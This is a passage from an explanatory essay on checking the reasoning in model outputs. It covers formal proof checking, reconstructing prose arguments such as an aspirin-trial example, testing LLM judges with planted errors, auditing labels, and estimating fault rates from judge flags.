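Another way to avoid translation errors is to have the model write in a formal language from the start. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete proofs. Most of the tasks use a language small enough to explain in a short prompt. The checking program ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error, so it does mechanically what a judge does in ProcessBench.

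Models with similar final-answer scores can differ widely in their proof scores. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91% on MATH 500, which grades only final answers, but 35%, 49% and 94% on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks. Some of the spread may reflect how quickly each model picks up an unfamiliar notation. ProofGrid's problems are entirely abstract, so a good score doesn't show that a model reasons well about medicine.

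Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote proofs containing steps they could recognize as invalid when shown those steps alone. This suggests showing a judge one step at a time, which seems to conflict with the poor results of the step-by-step prompt on olympiad proofs. The results may differ because a formal step lists everything it depends on, while a step in ordinary prose can depend on a sentence two pages away. An evaluator who isolates a step from prose should at least include the premises it uses.

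### What a formal proof leaves open

Mathematicians often use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement being proved follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. Lean does not check whether that statement means the same as the sentence in the paper.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but a typing error adds the condition that the number must also be below 2. No number meets both conditions, so the formal statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. Such errors are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a project that collects conjectures in Lean, uses its page in Reservoir, the Lean package index, to encourage contributors to report and fix incorrect versions.

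The formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result may well be correct, but no program has checked the argument in the paper.

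Some steps can't be put into Lean or first-order logic, such as the judgement that a trial in Australia applies to a patient in Brazil.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an August release of ten results, for which its model had formalized every argument in Lean. In the October release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 results had none.

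Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction from the same work. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the sign error to an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

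Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about those nobody has checked in Lean and expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Formal checking can't judge relevance, because confirming a proof doesn't show that the result is new or worth having.

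A model judge could help mathematicians decide which of the unformalized proofs to read first. Suppose 20 of the 216 are flawed, and a judge gets 12.3% of the flawed proofs and the same share of the sound ones wrong, in line with the best balanced accuracy that Naik and colleagues measured. It would flag about 18 of the flawed proofs and 24 of the sound ones. The mathematicians would then have 42 proofs to read first, more than half of them sound, and the 174 proofs that the judge passed would include two or three flawed ones. Those error rates come from olympiad problems, and a judge would probably do worse on research proofs, which are often longer and rely on results that few people know.

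## Checking arguments in research reports and other prose

The arguments in most research reports are written in ordinary prose and omit many steps that a formal proof would have to include. An evaluator can still check such an argument by writing down its conclusion, its stated and unstated premises, and the links between them.

### Laying out the aspirin argument

The original aspirin answer has three sentences, but its full argument has eight lines:

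1. Fewer people on aspirin than on placebo had heart attacks. (stated)
2. Aspirin caused the difference. (unstated)
3. Cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death at this age. (stated)
4. Aspirin doesn't cause as many deaths as it prevents. (unstated)
5. So healthy people over 70 who take aspirin live longer. (stated, from lines 1 to 4)
6. The person asking is like the people in the trial. (unstated)
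7. The harms of aspirin don't outweigh the longer life. (unstated)
8. So that person should take aspirin every day. (stated, from lines 5 to 7)

To find the unstated premises, the checker assumes that the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false, then tries to describe how that could happen. The difference in heart attacks might have been luck, or aspirin might have prevented some heart attacks but caused as many fatal bleeds. For each plausible explanation, the argument needs a premise that rules it out.

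The checker should write down the weakest premise that would complete the argument. "Aspirin never harms anyone" would also connect line 5 to line 8, but it is easy to refute and the answer doesn't depend on it.

For each link, the checker then asks what evidence would break it, and looks for that evidence.

| Link | What would break it | What ASPREE found |
|---|---|---|
| From the heart-attack counts to an effect of aspirin | A confidence interval that includes no effect | Hazard ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.15 |
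| From fewer heart attacks to a longer life | As many deaths from all causes on aspirin, or more | 558 deaths on aspirin, 494 on placebo |
| From the trial to the person asking | An important difference between them | Participants had no cardiovascular disease, dementia or physical disability, so a healthy person over 70 fits |
| From a longer life to the advice | A serious harm | 361 major bleeds on aspirin, 265 on placebo |

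Only the link to the person asking holds up. ASPREE leaves lines 2 and 4 without support, so the argument fails even though the trial doesn't prove them false. A line-by-line check of the answer missed the bleeding. Checking the argument catches it because the advice depends on an unstated premise about harm.

The checker should also note whether premises support a conclusion jointly or separately. Lines 1 to 4 support line 5 only as a group, so if any of them is false, the argument fails. An answer that advised *against* aspirin because it doesn't extend life and because it causes bleeding would have two separate reasons. If a later trial overturned one, the other would still support the advice.

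Writing down an unstated premise doesn't make it true. Some of the judges that graded olympiad proofs supplied a missing argument themselves and then passed the proof. A person reconstructing a prose argument can easily make the same mistake.

### How often readers notice a broken argument

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025) tested whether readers notice faulty reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture of a social situation, a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

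Some chains of reasoning were clean. In the others, the team removed a step that the verdict depended on, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description. Half of the verdicts matched the moral label that annotators had given the situation.

| Reasoning | Flagged, all verdicts | Flagged, verdict matched the label | Flagged, verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
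| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

The workers flagged every kind of chain, including clean ones, more often when the verdict did not match the label. The gap in flagging rates between chains with a missing step and clean chains was 27 points when the verdict matched the label and 21 points when it did not. Workers seem to have been more likely to complain when they disagreed with the verdict, but no better at spotting a missing step. Some of their complaints about clean chains may be fair, though, since a reader who rejects the verdict has reason to think something in the argument is wrong.

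Workers who agreed more with the verdict were also less likely to catch a planted flaw (a correlation of −0.29). Agreement averaged 4.21 among workers who had read clean reasoning, 4.08 among those who missed a flaw and 3.30 among those who caught it. Noticing an error could itself lower agreement, so, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that agreement makes people careless. The table is better evidence that the verdict matters, because workers were randomly assigned the verdict they saw.

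Confident wording reduced the share of flagged chains from 47.0% to 40.5%. These figures seem to include the clean chains, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

Moral judgements about pictures differ greatly from medical reports, and each worker answered only one quick yes/no question about errors. Some workers may also have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. A reader of the aspirin answer could similarly think "aspirin caused the difference" is too obvious to state, although it is one of the links that fail.

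### What to ask a judge about missing steps

Six models given the same general question as the workers had the same weakness, detecting 30% to 68% of the missing steps compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Asking again didn't help much. When Park and colleagues repeated the question five times on 50 chains with a missing step, the judge found the gap at least once in only 42% of the chains.

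Changing the question helped more:

| Instruction to the judge | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | Clean chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Use definitions of the three kinds of error | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

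The judge found the most missing steps when told to look for missing premises, but it also objected to half of the clean chains. Its balanced accuracy on missing steps was 55.5% with the general question, 79.5% with the definitions, and 70% when that instruction was added.

The definitions probably look more effective on this test than they would on others. While building the flawed chains, the team used a judge with the same three error types to confirm that each planted error was present, and redid the edit if the judge didn't find it. Chains with flaws that the judge couldn't detect were therefore less likely to enter the test.

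Definitions also help only with errors that the evaluator has thought of. Any argument relies on many unstated premises, most of them harmless, so a judge told to find one will usually succeed. The judge has to identify which premises matter for the subject, which takes some research.

### Questions with a plan for checking them

In *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches the web and writes challenging questions about a report's topic before anyone grades the report. Each question has a plan for what to extract from the report, what to look up elsewhere and how to compare the two.

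For the aspirin answer, a question might be "Does the evidence show that aspirin lengthens life?" The plan could be:

1. List each outcome that the report uses as evidence for a longer life.
2. Find the number of deaths from all causes in the same trial.
3. Check whether the report's conclusion agrees with that number, and whether the report mentions it.

A second agent, which can also search, carries out the plan. It starts from 10 points and deducts points for gaps in the logic, unsupported inferences and evidence the report ignores.

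Human raters gave the questions and plans an average score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for those a model wrote in one pass without search. Search helped most in making questions verifiable.

The team compared *DREAM* with two scores from an older test, DeepResearch Bench, in three small experiments. RACE grades a report against criteria that a model writes without search. FACT checks whether cited pages support the report's claims.

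| Experiment | Material | *DREAM* score | Older score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated reports | 20 questions, three reports each | 79.4 for current reports, 44.8 a year older, 22.3 two years older | RACE comprehensiveness: 50.0, 50.0 and 44.8 |
| Planted reasoning flaws | 10 pairs of reports | About 40% lower for the flawed report | RACE: about 9% lower |
| False claims with matching citations | 15 pairs of claims | Fell steadily as the share of false claims rose | FACT: stayed near 100% |

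The experiment with outdated reports tests coverage of current facts, which *DREAM* checks with a separate list of yes/no questions. One topic was the deadline for TikTok's owner to sell its American business. RACE checked whether the report gave the deadline, so a report with last year's date could pass. *DREAM* checked for the current date, January 23, 2026. The method can still fail, as when a year-old report on the supply of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs scored 82.8 and the current one scored 73.7.

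The experiment with planted flaws is the most relevant to arguments. The team produced two reports from the same sources for each of ten questions, such as how a price cut would affect sales. One report had sound reasoning, and the other read just as smoothly but contained flaws such as circular arguments, unsupported causal claims or selective evidence. RACE scored several of the flawed reports higher than their sound versions.

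Ten pairs is a very small sample, and a 40% drop in the score isn't a detection rate. A lower score also doesn't show that the agent found the flaw the team planted, because it may have deducted points for something else. Somebody would have to read the agent's reasons to find out.

In the experiment with false claims, each claim came with a page that supported it. One claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles. The FACT score stayed steady, as its design implies. *DREAM* searched for evidence independently, using neutral queries so that the search wouldn't favor the claim. A few of the "false" claims are debatable, such as the claim that widespread adoption of electric cars *may* increase emissions.

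A research agent can also score well on reasoning but badly on citations, so evaluators who care about both need to measure each one. Of three agents the team tested, the one with the highest reasoning score (69.2 out of 100) scored only 4.8 for citations, because it rarely attached a source to its claims.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A program can do some of this checking if the model records its reasoning in a fixed form. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) built a system, VERA, that does this for models that look for security bugs in code.

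In one example, a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it, which is a serious bug. A model correctly reported the bug but blamed the wrong line. A comment in the code suggested that a function removed an entry altogether, so the model assumed that the function released the entry's memory. The function only removed the entry from an index, and the real bug was a few lines further down. A programmer who trusted the explanation would have changed code that was correct.

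VERA requires the model to list the variables and operations involved, each change of state in order, the rules that the code breaks and the final verdict. Ordinary software then does most of the checking, such as whether each operation exists in the code and whether the verdict contradicts the record.

Across six models, flaws were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in records with incorrect ones, so a correct verdict was not evidence of sound reasoning, at least on this task. VERA found wrong changes of state in 39% of the records in both groups. It found contradictions involving the verdict in 64% of the records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect verdicts.

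Hu and colleagues also report that a judge reading free-form explanations missed errors in 86.8% of the cases where VERA found some. They calculate this figure by treating VERA's findings as correct. They also compare prose explanations with records in VERA's format, and a model might make mistakes in filling out a long form that it wouldn't make in a paragraph.

The check that comes closest to finding unstated premises still needs a language model, because no simple program can recognize an unsupported assumption. Hu and colleagues planted such assumptions in the records and tested whether VERA flagged them. With GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it flagged only 20% to 55%, depending on the type of bug. With a Mistral model, it flagged at least 90%, and it flagged at most 12% of the records with other planted faults. They call detection at this stage unreliable, which seems too harsh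 a description of the Mistral results, though the same model raised many false alarms when it did all the checks itself.

A similar record might work for medical reports, though VERA has only covered code. The model would list the population and outcome for each finding and conclusion, plus the size of effect for each finding. Software could then detect that the aspirin answer's evidence is about heart attacks while its conclusion is about length of life. A person would still have to decide whether the evidence justifies the conclusion.

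### Critiques for human graders

A judge can also write a critique, a short explanation of what is wrong with an answer, for a human grader to read. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with summaries in 2022. Graders found about 50% more flaws when they saw the critiques, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of expert-marked errors for testing such critiques. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of computer code. It sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

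Critiques may help people judge work that they couldn't have done as well themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people did worse than a small Qwen model on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The model got 46.09% right. People reached 53.12% when they critiqued the model's answers and 56.25% at the next stage, when they judged critiques. These percentages are consistent with a set of 128 questions, which would mean people beat the model's original answers by only 9 questions and then 13.

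Recent critics still misjudge sound work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that attempts open mathematical problems and has a built-in critic to check its proofs. The critic rejected one proof at every stage, although human referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions. The critic also accepted another proof that the referees rejected because a technical claim had no support in the cited references.

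The team showed the rejected proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognized how serious the gap was after seeing a human solution. Someone grading a critique therefore has to judge both whether each fault exists and how much it matters.

Memory of earlier drafts can also make a critic too lenient. On another problem, the critic that had seen the earlier drafts accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. Starting a new session for each review is an easy precaution.

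Invented faults can be very specific. In the VERA study, a GPT-4.1 judge rejected a sound record because of a "hallucinated" change of state at steps 12 and 15 that the record did not contain. A grader can dismiss such a complaint in seconds by looking at those steps. The grader should therefore ignore any complaint that doesn't quote the text and name the evidence against it. Requiring numbered source sentences similarly helped claim-checking judges.

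Graders should also write down their own verdict before they read the critique. Assessors in the TREC citation study agreed with GPT-4o more often when they had seen its grade first, and a persuasive critique could well influence graders more than a grade does.

Critiques need checking too, because a critic can correctly call a solution wrong but give a false reason. *RealCritic* (2025) reports that human checks of an older benchmark, CriticBench, found that it often misjudged the quality of critiques. *RealCritic* instead measures whether a critique leads to a better solution. This is closer to what a user wants, though a strong model could ignore a bad critique and solve the problem by itself.

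### When experts disagree about what follows

All these methods depend on someone being able to say whether a conclusion follows, and experts often disagree about that. Two cardiologists might accept every figure in ASPREE, yet one might conclude from the heart-attack result that there was no useful benefit, while the other might conclude that the trial had too few heart attacks to tell. A judge that marked the second down for bad reasoning would only be enforcing the first one's opinion.

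Reviews of scientific papers contain many such disputes. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 800 claims extracted from reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences. A judge reads the paper and decides whether it supports the reviewer's claim fully, partly or not at all, or whether the paper can't settle the question.

When the claims came straight from the papers, so that the right verdict was always "supported", the best judge was right 86.6% of the time. On 300 human-labelled claims from reviewers, no judge scored above 38%, even when given the whole paper. Always answering "partly supported" would have scored 35.7%. The team attributes the difficulty mainly to claims that mix facts with interpretation and claims that are only partly supported.

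However, the labels may be part of the difficulty. The team labeled all 800 claims twice, with models proposing the labels and a person settling disagreements. One set was based only on the discussion between authors and reviewers, and the other only on the paper. The two sets apparently match for just 175 claims, or 22%, when chance would produce about 20%. An author may concede a point that the paper doesn't settle, or dispute one that the paper seems to support, so a judge that reads only the paper can't be expected to predict the author's reply.

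Human annotators agreed far better on the same material. The two who labeled the 300 claims had a Cohen's κ of about 0.96. In the study of moral reasoning, two annotators confirmed the intended flaw in 95.8% of a sample of 120 chains. These results support the reply that people can recognize many flaws whatever their opinion of the conclusion. The support is limited because the *Peerify* annotators followed detailed guidelines and the flaws in the moral chains were inserted deliberately, while natural flaws are often vaguer.

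The reply works best for faults such as a contradiction, a circular argument or a switch from one outcome to another. A useful test is whether someone who likes the conclusion would also accept the criticism. A doctor who prescribes aspirin to healthy 75-year-olds can admit that fewer heart attacks don't guarantee a longer life. The same doctor might reject the criticism that the answer gives too little weight to bleeding, because that depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack, which patients also disagree about.

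An evaluator can ask two experts with different views to examine each criticism independently. If both accept it, the evaluator counts it as a flaw. If only one does, the evaluator records the dispute and checks whether the dispute appears in the report.

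## Testing the evaluator with planted errors and audited labels

Every check described so far can be wrong. A tester can measure how often this happens by planting faults in sound texts, or by asking people to label the faults that models make on their own.

### Planting an error

To plant an error, such as the swapped bleeding figures in the aspirin example, the tester follows six steps:

1. Choose a kind of fault that models really produce. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, drew up a list from a pilot study of research reports by models. It includes crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, and dropping a qualifier.
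2. Change one thing. If the tester swaps the bleeding figures and also deletes the guideline advice, a lower score doesn't show which fault the judge noticed.
3. Keep the style and length the same. A judge can pick out faulty texts without finding the fault if they are always shorter or clumsier.
4. Read the altered text against the original to confirm that the fault is there and is the only one. For *ReXErr* (2024), which planted errors in radiology reports, a clinician also reviewed 100 pairs to see whether the faulty reports were plausible.
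5. Include the clean twin and some harmless edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should change a verdict with changes of format, wording and length that shouldn't.
6. Hide the changes from the judge, as *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) does, and hold back part of the collection until the judge's prompt and cut-off are final.

The test will be too easy if the tester has a judge do the reading in step 4 and throws away the faults the judge can't find. This may have happened in the study of moral reasoning about pictures.

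Swapping the two bleeding figures changes one fact but not the answer's length. An omission is harder to plant, because deleting a sentence shortens the text and filling the gap adds a second change. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the answer unchanged and adding a requirement to the question. If the question now also asks about the main risk, an answer that never mentions bleeding becomes incomplete.

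### Judges that miss faults and judges that object to everything

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues ran an early large test of this kind in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then insert errors into its own answers. Students read every altered answer, because the model sometimes described an error in its explanation without making it in the text. The final set had 1,884 answers with errors of 22 types, from wrong units to the removal of a critical fact, and 516 answers with harmless edits.

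The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo did as a judge. A verdict counts as changed if the score moved, if an answer graded against a reference got less than full marks, or, when the judge compared a pair, if it preferred the original to a faulty answer or didn't rate a sound answer equal to the original. The last column is Youden's J, the first percentage minus the second. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags faulty and sound texts equally often.

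| What the judge had to do | Factual faults that changed the verdict | Harmless edits that changed the verdict | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer and explain | 46% | 29% | 0.17 |
| Score one answer with a rubric | 27% | 4% | 0.23 |
| Compare two answers on a named quality, with rules | 58% | 28% | 0.30 |
| Score one answer against the original | 89% | 37% | 0.52 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that a simple prompt works better than a rubric for scoring single answers. The simple prompt catches more faults, but it also reacts to far more harmless edits, and the rubric scores higher on J. The difference is small, and the harmless edits cover all kinds of questions while the faults in this column are factual. Still, counting false alarms changes the ranking.

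Llama-3-70B is the extreme case. When it had the original as a reference, it marked down 99% of the factual faults but also 87% of the harmless edits.

MAWILE, which automates much of the same design, found a similar problem in newer judges. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged 96% to 97% of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When a model degraded correct solutions, Luna detected 41% of the changes written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 55% of those written by Kimi K3. Across all the judges and tasks, switching between these two writers changed the detection rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but changed the reaction to harmless edits by only 0.5 points. Testers should therefore report who or what planted the errors along with the detection rate.

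Hassell and colleagues also run each judge several times on the unaltered texts, to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation between runs. When comparing answers from Search Arena, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict in fewer than 1% of repeats, but in 14% to 16% of cases after harmless edits. Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could pass every such test and still be consistently applying a bad rubric.

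### Natural errors are harder to find

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. However, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the test set, so it may not hold for errors that arose in another way.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers when its confidence is too low. The test covered both planted errors and the model's own wrong answers. Checks that relied on a judge withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors, depending on the type, and fixed rules withheld every planted error of the kind they check for. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

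The system also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers before anyone altered them. If those answers are typical, it hardly separated real errors from sound work, despite its impressive results on planted errors.

Natural faults may be harder to detect than planted ones because they are vaguer or because several occur together. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in mathematical models of planning problems, tests its detector on clean, planted and natural sets. For the natural set, 13 models each worked on the same 484 problems. A single output could contain several interacting errors, so experts labeled each output as a whole instead of assigning an exact type to every fault. This simplification is reasonable if the tester mainly wants a detection rate.

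A tester can also provoke errors, for example by removing the page about bleeding from a trial report and asking a model to summarize the rest. The model makes the mistake itself, but the tester knows roughly where to look.

The cleanest way to collect natural errors is to label a random sample without looking at any detector's output. Two experts did this for *HalluPeer* (2026), checking 1,161 real reviews of conference papers against the papers themselves, and found false statements in 20 (1.7%). Even a sample this large yielded too few errors to measure a detector precisely. If a detector caught 10 of the 20, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

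Sampling can take less labeling if a quick checker first sorts the claims. Suppose it marks 200 of 1,000 claims as doubtful, and people then label 100 of the doubtful claims and 100 of the others. They find 40 faults in the first group and 5 in the second. The raw fault rate in the sample is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, which is too high because doubtful claims are overrepresented. The full set should have about 200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.05 = 120 faults, or 12%. About 80 of those are among the doubtful claims, so the checker catches roughly 67% of the faults. A tester who labeled only the doubtful claims would miss the other 40.

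Huang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the claims in their test set, excluding the altered ones, were unsupported. This figure probably overstates how often the reports were wrong, because the researchers sampled important and doubtful claims more heavily.

### Where the correct labels come from

All these rates are accurate only if the labels are right. DeepFact tested that assumption with PhD students who had published in the field they were checking. Each student wrote research questions, deep research agents answered them in reports, and the students labeled claims from the reports. The claims included 143 with known answers. The team had planted an error in 120 of these, and the other 23 were narrow claims that a source clearly supported.

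The students got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. They knew there was a hidden test and that their full pay depended on it.

The team then let agents dispute the labels. When an agent disagreed with a label, it submitted its verdict and evidence, and the student changed the label if the agent's case was stronger than the existing one. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round of audits and to 90.9% after the third, with a more capable agent each time.

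Perhaps the students simply gave in to the agent. The published percentages for what happened to each hidden claim correspond to these counts:

| Student's first label | Agent's label | Student's label after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
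| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 72.7%. The students would have matched that score by copying it every time, but they reached 80.4%. In 19 of the 23 cases where the agent wrongly contradicted a student who was right, the student kept the right answer. The instructions may have helped, because the team told students that both they and the agent had made mistakes, and didn't reveal how accurate the agent was.

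This is decent evidence against blind deference, but only for the first audit, since the counts match that round's accuracy. Later agents were stronger and presumably more persuasive. The students also rechecked the same claims in every round, and no comparison group did so without an agent, so a second look might explain some of the gain.

The hidden claims were also mostly unsupported, if "contradicted" and "inconclusive" are counted together as they are when the team scores automatic checkers. Someone who marked every claim unsupported would get 120 of 143 right, or 83.9%, which makes the rise to 90.9% less impressive. Separate detection and false-alarm rates would show how much of the rise came from students becoming more suspicious.

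The audit reviewed only disputes, so it couldn't correct errors that the student and the agent shared. The same problem affects the team's reanalysis of SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. Their checker matched 84.6% of the labels, and after experts reviewed the mismatches, the team raised its estimate of the checker's accuracy to 94.7%. Some of the old labels were clearly wrong, but reviewing only the mismatches can never lower the checker's score. A fair audit also needs to review a random sample of the cases where the checker and the label agree.

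Building the collection took more than 400 hours of expert time. The first round of labeling took 65.5% of the expert effort on the test set, and the three audits took the rest. Replaying the records with audits of only a random three-quarters of the disputes gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, so a tester with less money could skip some of the audits.

### An answer key with errors in 42% of problems

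FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the revised benchmark, released on June 12. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, or 42% in total. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the point, and a judge that accepts its solution appears to have made an error. Scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable unless someone regrades the old answers.

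As models become more capable, their disagreements with an answer key are likely to become more useful. People still have to settle these disagreements, and the key could also be wrong on a problem where no model disagrees with it. Huang and colleagues number each version of their collection and record the changes, so that anyone reporting a score can name the version used.

### Agreement between annotators

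Many studies support their labels by showing that two annotators agreed. The simplest statistic is the share of items with the same label, but this can be high by luck when one label is common. Cohen's κ adjusts for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people label 100 claims and agree on 92. In one set, both mark 90 claims as supported and 2 as unsupported. They disagree on the other 8, and each marks 4 of those as supported. Each person has used "supported" 94 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. In another set, they agree on 46 supported and 46 unsupported claims and split the other 8 in the same way. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and κ is 0.84.

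The first pair's κ is low because there were hardly any faults on which they could show agreement, so it doesn't mean that they worked less carefully. A report should therefore include the full table of labels, or at least how often the annotators agreed on each label. With more than two annotators or missing labels, researchers often use Krippendorff's α, which also adjusts for chance.

Agreement about where a fault lies also depends on the scoring rule, because one annotator may underline a wrong number and another the whole sentence. When Belikova and Rykov compared individual annotators with the majority of the others, the average score was 0.29 if the underlined text had to match exactly and 0.65 if overlap earned partial credit. They propose a rule that accepts any mark inside the other annotators' marks. This allows for reasonable differences, but in their own test, a detector that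 underlined one character of each error scored a perfect 1.

Agreement statistics can't reveal a mistake that both annotators make. Two doctors who remember the old advice on aspirin could both mark that advice as correct and have a κ of 1. In DeepFact's pilot study, a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. Hiding claims with known answers among the items to be labeled can catch such errors.

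### How many flags are right

The single-prompt judge for medical notes had a detection rate of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Whether its flags are worth following up depends on how common faults are. Here is what to expect from 1,000 texts, with percentages based on the unrounded counts:

| | 30% of texts faulty | 5% of texts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts flagged | 111 of 300 | 18 of 50 |
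| Sound texts flagged | 43 of 700 | 59 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 24% |
| Faulty texts missed | 189 | 32 |

The judge performs equally well in both columns, but the second has many more sound texts, so the 6.2% of them that it wrongly flags outnumber the faults it catches. At the 1.7% fault rate that *HalluPeer* found in reviews, only about 9% of flags would be correct.

Test sets often have as many faulty texts as sound ones, so a larger share of flags is correct in testing than will be in use. If half the texts were faulty, 86% of this judge's flags would be correct.

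### Estimating the true fault rate

The same arithmetic can run backwards. Flags come from faulty texts that the judge catches and sound texts that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = detection rate × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate)

Solving for the fault rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

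If the judge flags 120 of 1,000 texts, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062), or about 19%. The raw flag rate of 12% would be an underestimate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for error in all three rates. The judge's two rates come from 293 faulty notes and 112 clean ones. With those numbers, the 95% interval for the fault rate runs from about 2% to 32%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the faulty notes came from the same consultation.

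The interval is wide mostly because there are so few clean notes. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling a small pilot set, perhaps ten texts of each kind, then labeling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

The formula works only if the detection and false-alarm rates differ, a requirement that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states. The denominator is J, so when J is small, a slight error in any rate produces a large error in the result. The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as a fault rate of −4% if the judge flagged only 50 of the 1,000 texts. Reporting this as zero is customary, but it doesn't show that the texts are free of faults.

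The formula underestimates the fault rate when its detection rate comes from planted errors and the judge catches natural errors less often. Suppose 30% of the texts are faulty but the judge catches only 20% of natural faults. It will flag about 10.3% of the texts. The formula, still using the 36.9% detection rate from planted errors, will put the fault rate at about 13%, which makes the graded models look better than they are.

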